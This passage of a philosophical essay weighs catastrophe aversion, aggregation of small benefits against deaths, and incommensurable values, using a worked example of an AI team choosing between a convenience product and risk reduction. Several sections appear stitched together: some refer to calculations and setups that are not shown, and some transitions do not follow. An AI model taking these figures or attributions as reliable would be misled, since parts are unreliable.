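Someone who thinks large numbers of simultaneous deaths are especially bad needs a different principle. Rheinberger and Treich define catastrophe aversion as preferring a less spread-out distribution of deaths when the expected number stays the same. Their example is the rule that the US president and vice president don't fly together, which makes it less likely that both die but more likely that one does. But they also quote the economist Thomas Schelling on a family of four that must fly when one of four planes is defective and nobody knows which.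 He recommends that they all take the same plane. Each person's risk is the same either way, but flying together almost eliminates the chance that some of them will be left to mourn the others.

Keeney (1980) showed in *Equity and Public Risk* that avoiding catastrophes can also conflict with spreading risk equally. Suppose two people have independent chances of dying. If one has a 20% risk and the other has none, the expected number of deaths is 0.2, and they can't both die. If each has a 10% risk, the expected number of deaths is still 0.2, but there is a 1% chance that both die.

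Let D(1) be the badness of one death and D(2) the badness of two deaths together. The expected badness is

(p + q) × D(1) + p × q × [D(2) − 2 × D(1)].

Equalising the risks increases p × q, so it makes things better only if D(2) is less than twice D(1), meaning that two deaths together are less than twice as bad as one. A catastrophe-averse person believes they are more than twice as bad. People who judge these risks only by the number of deaths therefore can't consistently be catastrophe-averse and also prefer to equalise the risks.

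*Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* (Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich, 2018) points out that Keeney's result assumes independent individual risks, which limits its relevance to real catastrophes. In a global disaster, people's risks are closely linked. Suppose everyone has a 1% chance of dying in a single event that would kill them all. If each person instead had a 1% chance of dying in a separate accident, the catastrophe would be avoided without making the risks less equal.

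However, it can make the results less equal. *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks* (Keeney and Winkler, 1985) distinguishes fairness in the process that exposes people to risk from fairness in who dies. If everyone dies or everyone survives, nobody does worse than anyone else. The economist Marc Fleurbaey has therefore objected that avoiding catastrophes means preferring unequal outcomes.

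Fleurbaey's own rule finds, for each outcome, the level of well-being that would be just as good if everyone had it, then averages those levels across the possible outcomes. With the square root, the shared gamble scores 53, the average of 81 and 25. The opposed gamble scores 49, because giving one person 81 years and the other 25 is as good as giving both 49. The shared gamble also beats the safe option, which scores 50. A planner using this rule would prefer one disaster that kills everyone or no one to separate accidents with the same expected number of deaths.

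*Can preferences for catastrophe avoidance reconcile social discounting with intergenerational equity?* (Bommier and Zuber, 2008) studies a planner who can have the opposite preference. The planner treats all generations equally but may be averse to risk about how many people ever exist. A risk-averse planner would rather lose the last generation for certain than take a 50% chance of losing the last two.

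Bommier and Zuber find that this aversion leads the planner to spend less on the future. If p is the chance that the world ends in any period, and c measures the strength of the aversion, the discount rate on future generations' welfare is p + (1 − p) × c. With p at 0.1% and c at 2%, the rate is about 2.1%, of which only 0.1 percentage points come from the chance of the world ending. The planner wants to avoid the worst case, in which a few early generations make sacrifices for later ones that never exist.

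In Bommier and Zuber's model, the planner can't change the chance that the world ends, so the model concerns saving for future generations, not safety work. Rheinberger and Treich's model covers spending that reduces the damage from a disaster. In it, a catastrophe-averse planner spends more than a utilitarian, but making the risk more catastrophic doesn't always increase that spending.

### How people judge large numbers of deaths

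Surveys give reason to doubt that most people are averse to catastrophes in this sense. *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results* (Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott, 1982) asked whether one certain death in a group of N people is equivalent to an independent 1-in-N risk of death for each member. Most respondents preferred the certain death. Rheinberger and Treich report that 100 out of 118 did so for a group of 100 people, but that 42 out of 53 people in a later replication preferred the independent risks. In another study, which asked 222 people about the London Underground, only 20% thought that 25 to 30 deaths in one accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents, while 67% thought the separate accidents were worse.

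Rheinberger and Treich find more evidence against catastrophe aversion than for it across the studies they review. But most of the studies put fewer than 1,000 lives at stake, and people's answers depend on how the question is worded. In one problem about a disease expected to kill 600 people, 72% chose to save 200 people for certain over a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When the same options were worded in terms of deaths, 78% chose the gamble.

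Some of these studies assume that the badness of d deaths in one event is d^γ. Deaths are worse when they happen together if γ is above 1, and less bad if it is below 1. One experiment on road accidents estimated γ at 0.84. If that figure also held for a billion deaths, they would be about 1/28 as bad as a billion separate deaths, and the small cut would be worth about 0.13 times as much as the saved hours. With γ at 1.1, the billion deaths would be about eight times as bad as separate ones, and the small cut would be worth 28 times as much as the hours. Nobody can learn the right figure from road accidents, but a small change in γ matters far more here than a prioritarian weight of 2.

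The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that for the largest disasters, society should give extra weight to deaths that happen together. He compares a certain loss of 200 lives with a one-in-a-million chance of losing 200 million, about two-thirds of the US population. The expected number of deaths is the same, but he thinks losing 200 million people would do much more than a million times the harm to society of losing 200. One possible reason is that the survivors would lose the hospitals, farms and governments they rely on. Prioritarians can count that harm too, because it leaves the survivors worse off. In the worked example, if each of the seven billion survivors lost five good years, that would add 35 billion life-years to the 40 billion lost by the dead, before any extra weight is applied.

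## Whether many small benefits can outweigh a few grave harms

Prioritarians give some people's gains more weight than others', but they still add everyone's gains together, so enough saved hours can outweigh a death. Many philosophers object to adding gains across people.

### The man in the transmitter room

The best-known example is from T. M. Scanlon's book *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Equipment in the transmitter room of a television station has fallen on a man named Jones and is giving him extremely painful electric shocks. Rescuers can free him only by switching off the transmitter for 15 minutes, which would interrupt a World Cup match that has an hour left. If they wait until the match ends, his injury won't get worse, but he will be in pain for another hour. With 100 million viewers, the interruption would add up to nearly 2,900 years of missed football. Scanlon thinks the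 rescuers should free Jones at once, however many people are watching.

Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, describes a driverless train that will kill an unconscious man unless a bystander stops it. Stopping it would make all the passengers somewhat late. Curran thinks the bystander must stop the train no matter how many passengers there are.

One way to defend this is to say that delays never add up to anything as bad as a death, which is a lexical claim about value. Curran instead defends a claim about duty, that even if enough delays add up to a worse outcome, it would still be wrong to let the man die to prevent them. Someone who holds this view could agree that the saved hours in the worked example have more total value than a life and still say the team must save the life.

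The main argument for this view is the separateness of persons, an idea that Rawls and Robert Nozick used against utilitarianism. One man will die unless the train stops. If it stops, each passenger will be a little late, but nobody will experience the sum of the delays. Frances Kamm adds that weighing the man's life against other people's lateness fails to take seriously what he stands to lose.

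Some philosophers go further and say that numbers never count. Marina Moreno defends this position in Intergenerational Justice Review's *Existential and unknown risks for future generations* (2022), starting from a case by John Taurek. A supply of medicine can save either five people or one man, David, who needs all of it. Saving the five would be better for each of them and worse for David, and Taurek saw no further point of view from which five deaths are worse than one. Moreno favours the philosopher Lübbe's solution, a lottery between David and the five that gives each of the six a 50% chance of survival.

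Few people would toss a coin to decide whether to save one person or a million, and Moreno admits that large catastrophes are a great challenge for her view.

### Counting only claims that are close enough

Partial aggregation takes into account how many people are affected, but only when the harms are similar in size. Francis (2024) describes the most popular version, by Alex Voorhoeve, in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*. In this version, each person has a claim against being harmed, and greater harms give rise to stronger claims. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim. The right choice satisfies the greatest total of relevant claims, weighted by strength. Preventing a million people from breaking one leg can therefore take priority over preventing one person from breaking both, but preventing any number of headaches cannot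 take priority over saving a life.

Voorhoeve bases a claim's relevance on what people may refuse to give up for others. Curran turns this into a "sacrifice test", under which a claim to be spared a smaller harm is relevant only if a person may refuse to suffer that harm to save someone else from the greater one. Nobody has to become quadriplegic to save a stranger's life, so ten people facing quadriplegia can outweigh one facing death. But it would be wrong to let a stranger die to avoid a headache, so claims to be spared headaches are not relevant when a life is at stake.

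An hour of paperwork fails this test too, because it is about 1/350,000 of the 40 years each victim in the worked example would lose. If the team could save one victim for certain, partial aggregation would require the team to do so, even though the 100 million saved hours are worth 285 times as much as that person's 40 years on the earlier arithmetic.

Partial aggregation makes preferences circular, a problem familiar from the sequence argument. Enough lost legs can outweigh a death, and enough broken fingers can outweigh those lost legs, but no number of broken fingers can outweigh the death. Francis accepts that partial aggregation has this result even when nothing is uncertain. A defender can explain the circle by saying that a claim's relevance depends on which claims compete with it, so broken fingers may count against lost legs but not against a death, though the preferences are still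 circular.

### Norcross and everyday risks

Norcross begins *Comparing Harms* with a case that troubles consequentialists, who judge acts by their results. A vast number of people have minor headaches that will last another hour unless someone kills an innocent person. For a consequentialist, whether the killing is right depends on how bad the headaches are in total compared with the death.

Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, argues that almost everyone is committed to saying that enough headaches can be worse than a death. The argument has two premises:

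1. It is better for one person to die than for five million people each to face a one-in-a-million risk of dying.
2. It is better for five million people each to face that risk than for a large number of people to have a moderate headache for 24 hours.

The first premise is plausible because the risks would cause five deaths on average. The second matches how people behave, since they drive to the pharmacy for aspirin even though each trip puts others at a small risk. If "better than" is transitive, it follows that one death is better than the headaches. A country makes a similar trade-off on a larger scale when it lets people drive at 70 miles an hour instead of 50, accepting more deaths to save travel time.

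The usual reply is that accepting a risk of death is different from accepting a death. A pedestrian put at tiny risk by people driving to the pharmacy has only a weak complaint against any of them, but someone who is certain to die without help has a very strong complaint if others choose to relieve their own headaches instead.

Francis supports this reply with the example of in-flight entertainment systems. By one estimate, air pollution killed about 3.3 million people in 2015, and these systems account for 0.003% to 0.01% of the world economy. If pollution is proportional to economic activity, making them kills 100 to 330 people a year. Most people don't conclude that airlines should remove the screens. But suppose the factories that make them leaked a chemical that was sure to kill several known people with a rare allergy each year. The case for closing the factories seems much stronger,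 although fewer people would die.

This reply can block Norcross's argument in two ways. Someone who looks only at each person's prospects can reject the first premise, because a person facing certain death has a much stronger claim than any of the five million people facing a small risk. But that means letting five people die on average to save one. On Francis's own theory, both premises are true but the conclusion is false, so the rankings again form a circle.

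Joe Horton finds it bizarre to hold that no number of trivial harms can outweigh the death of a known person, but that enough of them can outweigh a death when nobody knows who will die. Francis answers that in the second case no particular person has a powerful complaint. Anyone who accepts this answer still concedes that convenience can sometimes justify deaths that are certain to happen. Nobody knows who would die in a global catastrophe, so on this view its victims would have weaker complaints than known victims.

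### What each person gains from a lower risk

The worked example can now be divided by person. Suppose the catastrophe would kill one billion of the world's eight billion people, and nobody can tell which billion. If it happens, each person has a one-in-eight chance of losing 40 years, or 350,400 hours. Ex ante, meaning in terms of each person's prospects, the expected gain is

large cut: 1/10,000 × 1/8 × 350,400 hours = 4.38 hours

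small cut: 1/1,000,000 × 1/8 × 350,400 hours = 0.0438 hours, or about 2.6 minutes.

The product gives each of its 100 million users one hour. With the large cut in risk, everyone on Earth, including the product's users, gains more from the risk project than from the product. Nobody therefore has a claim in favour of the product, and the risk project is better without any need to add up benefits across people.

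If the team builds the product instead of making the small cut in risk, each user gains about 57 minutes on balance, and each of the other 7.9 billion people loses 2.6 minutes. Without aggregation, the strongest individual claim decides the matter, so the team should build the product. Partial aggregation gives the same result if 2.6 minutes is too little to count against 57. If it does count, the losses outweigh the users' gains by about 3.6 to 1, and the team should lower the risk. The sacrifice test gives no clear answer, because refusing to give up 2.6 minutes to spare a stranger an hour of paperwork seems ungenerous but perhaps not wrong.

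If claims are not added up across people, the product is the better choice whenever the cut in risk is worth less than half an hour to each person, which is true of any cut below about 1 in 88,000. The users would then lose more if the risk project were chosen than anyone else would lose if the product were chosen. The product has the higher expected value only when the cut is below about 3 in 10 million. Between those two figures, refusing to add up claims means choosing the product even though the risk project has the higher expected value.

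These results depend on whether people know who would die. If they knew which billion would die, each of those billion would gain 21 minutes from the small cut. If the catastrophe were extinction, everyone would gain 21 minutes. A gain of that size is much harder to dismiss as irrelevant.

If nobody yet knows who the product's users will be, each person has a 1-in-80 chance of being one, and the product's expected value to each person is 45 seconds. The small cut is then better for everyone. Moreno uses similar reasoning to explain how people who reject aggregation can support a policy of sending help where it will save the most lives. Before a disaster, no one knows where they will be, so the policy improves everyone's chances.

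A company could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same two projects before and after learning who its customers were. This is a reason to doubt that individual prospects are enough to decide between the projects.

### Claims that arise only if the catastrophe happens

An ex post view looks at what happens to people in each possible outcome. *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk* (Curran 2022) gives an example of how this differs from an ex ante view. Bernard has a deadly disease and needs all five available doses of a medicine. One dose each would protect five other people, exactly one of whom will otherwise develop the disease. Ex ante, Bernard has the strongest claim because he faces almost certain death, while each of the others faces a one-in-five risk. Ex post, one person dies whether the doses go to Bernard or to the other five, so there is an equally strong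 claim on each side, although nobody yet knows which of the five would die.

Heikkinen (2022), in *Strong Longtermism and the Challenge from Anti-Aggregative Moral Views*, prefers the ex ante view because of a case adapted from Johann Frick. A million children will die without a vaccine. One vaccine is 99% effective, so 10,000 children will still die, but nobody can predict which. The other protects every child except 10,000 who carry a known gene, whom it kills. The two vaccines are equivalent on an ex post view. The ex ante view favours the first because it gives every child a 99% chance of survival.

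On an ex post view, the claims in the worked example start as those of the billion people who would each lose 40 years if the catastrophe happened. To allow for the small chance that the project makes any difference, Curran multiplies each claim by the change in probability before asking whether it is relevant. The discounted claim is 21 minutes for the small cut (350,400 hours × 1/1,000,000) and 35 hours for the large cut.

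Someone could instead compare the claims before discounting them for probability. An hour is irrelevant next to a death, so the saved hours would not count, and the risk project would win however little it lowered the risk. Curran rejects this order using the example of a new flight path that would save many passengers time but create a tiny risk of a plane falling on the only inhabitant of a remote island. If relevance were decided before discounting, no amount of saved time could justify the route. The two-level rule for catastrophes has the same problem.

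| Method | Large cut | Small cut | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ex ante, for each of eight billion people | 4.4 hours | 2.6 minutes | 1 hour |
| Ex post, for each victim, discounted first | 35 hours | 21 minutes | 1 hour |
| Ex post, for each victim, relevance first | 40 years | 40 years | 1 hour |

With Curran's order, the hour is still a stronger claim than the 21 minutes, so a view without aggregation still favours the product over the small cut. Partial aggregation is more likely to count 21 minutes than 2.6 minutes, and if it counts the 21 minutes, the small cut wins by the same 3.5 to 1.

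Francis describes a further method, which judges relevance separately within each possible outcome. The hours don't count in the one-in-a-million case where the project prevents the catastrophe, but they count in full in every other case, because nothing competes with them there. Weighting the results by probability and adding them up again favours the small cut by 3.5 to 1. But Francis knows of nobody who accepts this method, and he finds it very implausible. Under it, enough broken fingers would outweigh a 99% risk of one person's death, because the fingers count in full in the 1% of cases where that person would have survived anyway.

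### Curran's case against long-term projects

Curran applies both perspectives to a harder choice, where the alternative to AI safety is saving lives. Arthur, a philanthropist, can pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients. Or he can fund AI security research that lowers the probability of a fatal catastrophe in a country of 100 million people from one in a million to one in two million. The research saves 50 lives in expectation.

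Ex ante, each patient faces almost certain death, while each citizen's risk would fall by five in ten million. A view without aggregation favours the patients. Partial aggregation does too, unless such tiny risks are relevant to a certain death. Curran uses the sacrifice test to argue that they aren't. Harry sees a child choking across a road with poor visibility, and if he crosses, there is a very small chance that a car will kill him. Most people think Harry must cross, so his claim to avoid that small risk is not relevant to the child's claim.

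Curran agrees that, judged ex post, Arthur could choose to save the 50 if each citizen faced a separate risk. About 50 more people would then almost certainly die without the research, and he could justify his choice to the patients by pointing to those deaths. But in an AI catastrophe the deaths come together, so either 100 million people die or, far more probably, nobody does. Arthur would be letting ten people die when it is 99.99995% certain that his donation will save no one.

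Curran extends the argument to projects meant to help people in the far future. These people's claims are very weak, both ex ante and ex post, because hardly anything we do now changes the probability of a distant outcome by much. A high starting risk doesn't strengthen their claims, except that the claims of people who expect to be badly off might deserve extra weight. Curran allows for a few exceptions, such as money left in trust, which might reliably help people long after the donor's death.

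How weak a claim is depends on what it is weighed against. If each citizen has 40 years left to live, the research gives them about 10 minutes of expected life. That is about 1/2,000,000 of what each patient stands to lose, but a sixth of the time gained by someone who saves an hour of paperwork. Curran's argument therefore counts much more strongly against safety work that competes with medicine than against safety work that competes with a modest gain such as less paperwork.

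Curran acknowledges that the argument may count against the views it starts from. The argument would also rule out many ordinary precautions against natural disasters. She suggests that perhaps no moral theory can both require the bystander to stop the train and permit people to work on catastrophic risks.

### Francis's defence of small risks

Francis thinks a theory can do both. He imagines a one-in-10,000 chance that eight million New Yorkers will die, while 100 Texans face certain death. Rescuers can either eliminate the risk to the New Yorkers or save the Texans. Protecting New York would save 800 people in expectation, but the standard ex ante and ex post versions of partial aggregation both favour saving the Texans.

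Francis's argument begins with a lottery that will select 800 of the eight million New Yorkers to die. Rescuers can save either those 800 or one Californian, Ted. Each New Yorker has only a one-in-10,000 risk of dying, so the ex ante view implies that the rescuers should save Ted. Francis thinks this is plainly false. If the rescuers should save the 800, then each New Yorker's small risk must be relevant when weighed against Ted's certain death.

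In another version of the lottery, either all eight million die or none do, with the same risk for each person. Francis argues that each New Yorker's claim is as relevant as before, because respecting the separateness of persons means judging each person's claim without considering how many others could benefit too. The New Yorkers' claims are then also relevant to the Texans', and there are enough of them to outweigh the Texans' claims.

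Anyone who disagrees must either save Ted or say that a New Yorker's claim weakens when her neighbours' fates depend on the same event. Curran takes the second position. She thinks expected numbers matter only when they indicate what will probably happen, and Arthur will probably save no one. But separate and linked deaths differ only at the level of the whole group. Each New Yorker has the same chance of dying either way, so it is hard to see how a theory based on individual claims could treat the two cases differently.

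Francis uses another lottery against the ex post view. Suppose 99 million people each hold one of 100 million tickets, and whoever holds the winning ticket will die. Rescuers can either stop the lottery or prevent 99 million other people from breaking a finger. There is a 99% chance that someone will die, so on an ex post view the fingers don't count. But if only one of the ticket holders, Bill, were in the lottery, the fingers obviously would count, since it is permissible to drive to hospital with a broken finger even though this puts pedestrians at a tiny risk. Bill's risk is one in 100 million in both cases. On the ex post view, then, whether the fingers count against his claim depends on how many other people hold tickets.

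In Francis's own theory, the "strength" of a claim can mean three things: its ability to stay relevant, its ability to make other claims irrelevant, and its weight when the relevant claims are added up. The first depends on how bad the harm would be if it happened, and the other two depend on the expected loss. A small risk of death can therefore count against a certain death without making a broken finger irrelevant.

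For the small cut in the worked example, the catastrophe could kill anyone, so everyone's claim to a lower risk is relevant. Each claim is worth only 2.6 minutes in expectation, which is too little to make a gain of an hour irrelevant. All the claims therefore count, and the small cut wins by the same margin as under expected value. A one-in-a-trillion cut would lose under both approaches. Francis's theory forbids trading a known person's life for convenience, and it avoids the excessive weight that the two-level rule gives to tiny changes in risk.

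One difficulty for any ex ante view is how to identify the people whose prospects count. Francis imagines a virus that will kill Superman and seriously harm everyone else in a city. Rescuers know that Superman is either Clark Kent or Bruce Wayne, but they don't know which. If they assess the risk to each man under his ordinary name, both have a 50% risk of death. If they assess the risk to "Superman", one man faces certain death, and the harms to everyone else may become irrelevant. Francis suggests using each person's own assessment of their risk, which works when the rescuers and the people in danger have the same information. A company that knows much more than the public about the dangers of its AI systems doesn't meet this condition.

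### People alive now and people who may exist later

Heikkinen asks whether views that limit aggregation are compatible with strong longtermism, the claim that in many decisions people ought to do whatever is best for the far future. In one case, a donor can spend a million dollars saving one life now or set up a foundation that will treat minor ailments in at least a million people over hundreds of years. Views that limit aggregation favour saving the life. In a second case, the donor can give cash to about a thousand extremely poor households or fund AI research with a tiny chance of greatly helping a vast number of future people. Heikkinen thinks the most plausible of these views favour the cash, though they might not if the research had an overwhelmingly higher expected value.

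Heikkinen also argues that coming into existence may be a smaller benefit to a person than escaping extreme poverty. Preventing extinction would then, like the foundation, give a moderate benefit to an enormous number of people. This argument applies only to people who don't exist yet, because extinction would mean an early death for anyone alive today.

Moreno likewise concludes that rejecting aggregation probably undermines longtermism, although it still permits work on extinction risks that has a good enough chance of success. Her argument that everyone could agree in advance to save the greater number works only for people alive now. They already know they aren't part of a future generation, so a policy of putting the far future first would never be in their interests.

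The view that we can barely influence the far future concerns future people, but Curran's argument also applies to people already alive, such as Arthur's 100 million citizens, whose claims are weak only because the research lowers their risk by so little. Her argument is about what people owe to others, so it doesn't count against reasons people may have to protect themselves.

For people alive now, the size of the reduction in risk is crucial. Shulman and Thornley's programme would lower the probability of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points. If each victim had 40 years left to live, this would give every living person about nine more days of expected life. Someone who refuses to add up small claims across people could still choose that programme over an hour of convenience for each person.

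Most individual projects achieve much less. If the programme consisted of 1,000 equal projects, each would be worth about 13 minutes per person, and a team could reasonably choose a product that saves each user an hour instead. Yet if each project replaced a different product with 100 million users, the average person would gain the nine days and lose only 12.5 hours of saved time. A team that compares one project with one product can therefore leave almost everyone worse off than a government that compares the two programmes as a whole.

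The intuition that lives outweigh headaches, or that Jones's pain outweighs a football match, does not automatically apply to small cuts in risk. Jones is a particular man in severe pain, whereas the small cut gives each person an expected gain of 2.6 minutes, so nobody has a comparable claim to it. Someone could insist on freeing Jones at once and still choose the saved hours over the small cut. Favouring the cut would require adding up billions of very small expected gains, which Francis's theory allows but the standard versions of partial aggregation may not.

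## When two goods have no common measure

Weighing 2.6 minutes of expected life against an hour less of paperwork requires an exchange rate between life and saved time. There may be no correct rate, and some people think lives and convenience can't be ranked against each other at all.

### Incommensurable, incomparable and outranked

Followers of Pythagoras discovered that the side and the diagonal of a regular pentagon have no common unit, because no length fits a whole number of times into both. Anyone can still see that the diagonal is longer. The philosopher Ruth Chang, in her *Introduction* to a 1997 collection of essays, similarly uses "incommensurable" for things that no single scale of units can measure, and points out that one act can be morally better than another without being better by 2.34 units. Two options are incomparable if neither is better and they aren't equally good either.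 (Chang herself uses "incomparable" more narrowly, because she thinks there is a fourth way for options to compare.)

Lexical priority differs from both. If one death outranks any number of lost hours, then for any two outcomes, either one ranks higher or they tie, so the ranking is complete. James Griffin called this "trumping" and counted it as a kind of incommensurability, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* notes that trumping is compatible with measuring both values precisely.

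It is easy to mistake a refusal to compare two goods for a belief that one is worth more. Joseph Raz gives the example of offering someone a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. Most people would be indignant, and Raz thinks that refusing to weigh companionship against money is part of what makes a person capable of such a relationship. But he denies that companionship is worth more than money. If it were, anyone who took the money would be acting against reason, whereas Raz thinks they have chosen a different kind of life. People who are offended by a price on human life may likewise be refusing to compare lives with money, rather than ranking lives higher.

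Chang adds that one thing can be better or worse than another only in some respect. The product is better at saving its users' time, and the risk project is better at averting deaths. The team wants to know which project does more good overall. Chang allows that "overall" may just stand for a list of everything relevant, and such a list doesn't guarantee a ranking.

### The small-improvement argument

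The main argument that some options are neither better, worse nor equally good starts from hard choices in ordinary life. Raz imagines a person who could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither career seems better. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, sets out the general form:

1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+, a slightly improved version of A, is better than A.
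3. A+ is not better than B.
4. Therefore A and B are not equally good.

If two options were equally good, anything better than one would also be better than the other. In Chang's example, an extra $1,000 would improve a legal career without making it better than a career in philosophy. The two careers therefore can't be equally good.

Suppose the team has argued for weeks about the product and the small cut, and still can't say that either is better. Then an engineer finds a way for the product to save each user 66 minutes instead of 60. If the two projects had been exactly equal, the extra six minutes would make the product better, but most people would probably feel as torn as before.

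An obvious objection is that one project may be better without anyone being able to tell. Chang replies with a cup of coffee and a cup of tea. A person who has tasted both may find that neither tastes better, and that a slightly more fragrant tea wouldn't beat the coffee either. It is hard to see what this person could be ignorant of. (Jeff McMahan suggested that the taste of one drink might fade before the taster had savoured the other, and reported that this had happened to him with whiskeys. Chang proposed using two dresses instead, since both can be in view at once.)

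But people know their own tastes in a way that nobody knows how 100 million free hours compare with 1,000 deaths. Chang's other example is closer to the team's choice. An appointments committee studies the work of two philosophers in detail, consults experts around the world and concludes that neither has shown more talent. The committee then has positive evidence that neither is better, rather than just lacking evidence that one is. This reasoning is available only to people who have investigated as thoroughly as the committee, so a team that has spent an afternoon on the question should take seriously the possibility that it just doesn't know how the options compare.

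Chang also has a version of the argument that doesn't rely on any particular judgement. If we lower the legal career's salary enough, it becomes worse than the philosophical career, and if we then raise the salary enough, it becomes better. If one dollar can never turn the legal career from worse to better, then at some salary it is neither. The two careers can't be equally good at that salary, because adding 50 cents would then make the legal career better and subtracting 50 cents would make it worse, so a difference of one dollar would be enough to turn it from worse to better.

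### Vagueness

The argument about dollars looks suspiciously like the puzzle about height, in which no single millimetre seems to separate tall people from the rest. John Broome and others think that hard choices are borderline cases of "better than", just as some people are borderline cases of "tall". If the product and the small cut in risk are incomparable, then it is false that the product is better, that it is worse or that the two are equal. If the comparison is vague, none of these claims is definitely true or definitely false.

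The small-improvement argument doesn't show which of these explanations is correct. *The small improvement argument* (2008) makes this criticism, and Gustafsson (2013) concludes that the argument fails because some of its comparisons might be indeterminate. Chang accepts that the argument alone is consistent with vagueness, but argues separately that hard choices are not borderline cases.

Broome goes further and claims that vagueness leaves no room for incomparability. He relies on the collapsing principle: if it is false that B is better than A, but not false that A is better than B, then A is better than B. Suppose the two careers were incomparable over a range of salaries with a vague upper end. At a salary near that end, it would be false that philosophy was better but indeterminate whether law was. The principle implies that law is better at that salary, so it wasn't a borderline case.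 Since Broome thinks the ends of any such range would be vague, he concludes that there is no such range. Gustafsson offers a counterexample to the principle, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recommends caution about Broome's conclusion because others have found more counterexamples.

### Why a difference in kind is not enough

If saved hours and early deaths are incomparable, the difference in kind between them can't be the whole explanation, as Chang's nominal–notable comparisons show. In these comparisons, a notable example of one kind of creativity beats a nominal, or barely adequate, example of another. Mozart was clearly more creative than Talentlessi, an invented and very bad painter, even though music and painting are very different. That same difference therefore can't fully explain why it seems impossible to say whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative.

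The same is true of hours and deaths. Averting 1,000 deaths is obviously better than saving one person an hour of paperwork, even to people who have no idea what that hour is worth. If the small cut in risk and the product can't be ranked, the reason must involve the number of hours.

Chang turns this observation into an argument that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable too. She imagines a series of artists from Talentlessi up to Michelangelo, each slightly better than the last in one respect. Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi, and Chang thinks such a small change could never make two artists incomparable. If so, Mozart is comparable with every artist in the series, including Michelangelo. But neither of the two is more creative, and they aren't equally creative. Chang concludes there is a fourth relation, which she calls being "on a par".

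Applied to the team's choice, this argument would start with a product that saves one person an hour and add one user at a time up to 100 million. The product and the small cut in risk would then be on a par. On Wlodek Rabinowicz's account, two options are on a par if it is rationally permissible to prefer either one.

Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that the series works only because "comparable with" is vague. If adding one user never changes whether the projects are comparable, that may be for the same reason that adding one millimetre never seems to change whether someone is tall.

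Other philosophers think that all such options are comparable in the ordinary way. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2023), in *The case for comparability*, argue from the logic of words like "better", "taller" and "sillier". We know that if John is "glofer" than Mary and Mary is glofer than Fred, then John is glofer than Fred, even if we don't know what "glof" means. They think the same logic includes a further principle, that if two things can be assessed for how good they are, then one is at least as good as the other. They argue that certain obviously valid inferences need this principle, and that denying it has absurd consequences.

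The principle applies only if "good" has the same meaning throughout, which may be why it sounds odd to ask whether a cup of coffee is better than the latest Star Wars film. In a companion paper, Dorr and colleagues acknowledge that critics may reject the principle because of its controversial consequences. If Dorr and colleagues are right, either one of the team's projects is better or the projects are exactly equal, so they can be neither on a par nor incomparable. But the team could not learn which of these is true from a proof that one of them must be.

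### A range of exchange rates

The team can represent this uncertainty or gap in value by using a range of exchange rates instead of one. Let r be the number of hours of life that a saved hour is worth. Measured in years of life, the projects are worth

product: r × 11,400

risk project: cut in probability × 40 billion.

One project counts as better only if it is worth more at every admissible rate, meaning every value of r that a reasonable person could accept. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved a general result of this kind in 2004. They dropped the assumption that a person can rank every pair of gambles but kept the other main assumptions of expected utility theory. They showed that a set of utility functions can represent such a person's preferences, and that the person prefers one gamble to another only if every function in the set gives it at least as much expected utility.

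Suppose r can be anything from 0.1 to 10. Someone who would spend a free hour on something barely more enjoyable than paperwork might choose the bottom of the range. Someone who would give up ten hours at the end of a long life to avoid one miserable hour now would choose the top. The table shows the value of each cut in risk as a multiple of the product's value.

| Hours of life per saved hour | Large cut, against 60 minutes each | Small cut, against 60 minutes each | Small cut, against 66 minutes each |
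|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3,500 | 35 | 32 |
| 1 | 350 | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| 3.5 | 100 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 35 | 0.35 | 0.32 |

The large cut beats the product at any conversion rate up to about 350, which covers the whole range. The two values are hard to convert into each other, but that hardly affects the choice in this case.

The small cut beats the product only at rates below about 3.5. The admissible range includes rates on both sides of that figure, so there is no verdict. Raising the modest gain by 10%, to 66 minutes each, lowers the crossover to about 3.2, which is well inside the range. As in the small-improvement argument, there is still no verdict, even though the 66-minute product is better than the 60-minute one at every rate.

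A large enough change does produce a verdict. With fewer than about 35 million users, the small cut would be better at every rate, and with more than about 3.5 billion users the product would be. For the original product with 100 million users, there is no verdict for any cut between about 3 in 100 million and 3 in a million. (The ends of these ranges are no more exact than the limits of 0.1 and 10, which are invented. A range of probabilities would widen the gap further.)

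This works only because the lowest rate is above zero. If a saved hour might be worth nothing, no number of hours could make the product better at every rate. *Incomparability and the Huge Improvement Arguments* explores cases in which even an enormous improvement might not settle a comparison. It also argues that an option with one good feature and one bad feature may be neither good, bad, nor roughly neutral overall. An AI system that offers faster growth but also a risk of extinction might be such an option.

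If the problem is ignorance, one rate is correct and the team could try averaging over the possibilities. Suppose rates of 0.1, 1 and 10 hours of life per saved hour are equally likely. The average is 3.7, so the product is worth about 42,000 years of life, narrowly more than the small cut's 40,000. But the team could equally well measure everything in saved time. An hour of life is then worth 10, 1 or 0.1 saved hours, which also averages 3.7. The small cut is now worth about 148,000 years of saved time, 13 times the product's 11,400. Both calculations use the same estimates, so the choice of unit alone reverses the result.

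### Choosing without a ranking

The team still has to do something. On one view, often called optimisation, a choice is justified only if the chosen option is at least as good as every alternative, so neither choice can be justified if the projects are incomparable. Amartya Sen defends a weaker standard, which he calls maximisation and which requires only that the chosen option be no worse than any alternative. Neither project is worse than the other, so the team may choose either. Raz agrees that both choices can be justified, and thinks the will, rather than reason, decides between them.

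Chang disagrees. She thinks every justified choice depends on a comparison of the options. In her example, the judge of a piano competition has to award first prize for musical talent to Anastice or Beatrice. If the two can't be compared in talent, the judge can't justify the choice to the loser, even by pointing out that Anastice played the judge's favourite Chopin. Chang counts parity as a comparison, so the team could justify either project if the two were on a par, but not if they were incomparable in her sense.

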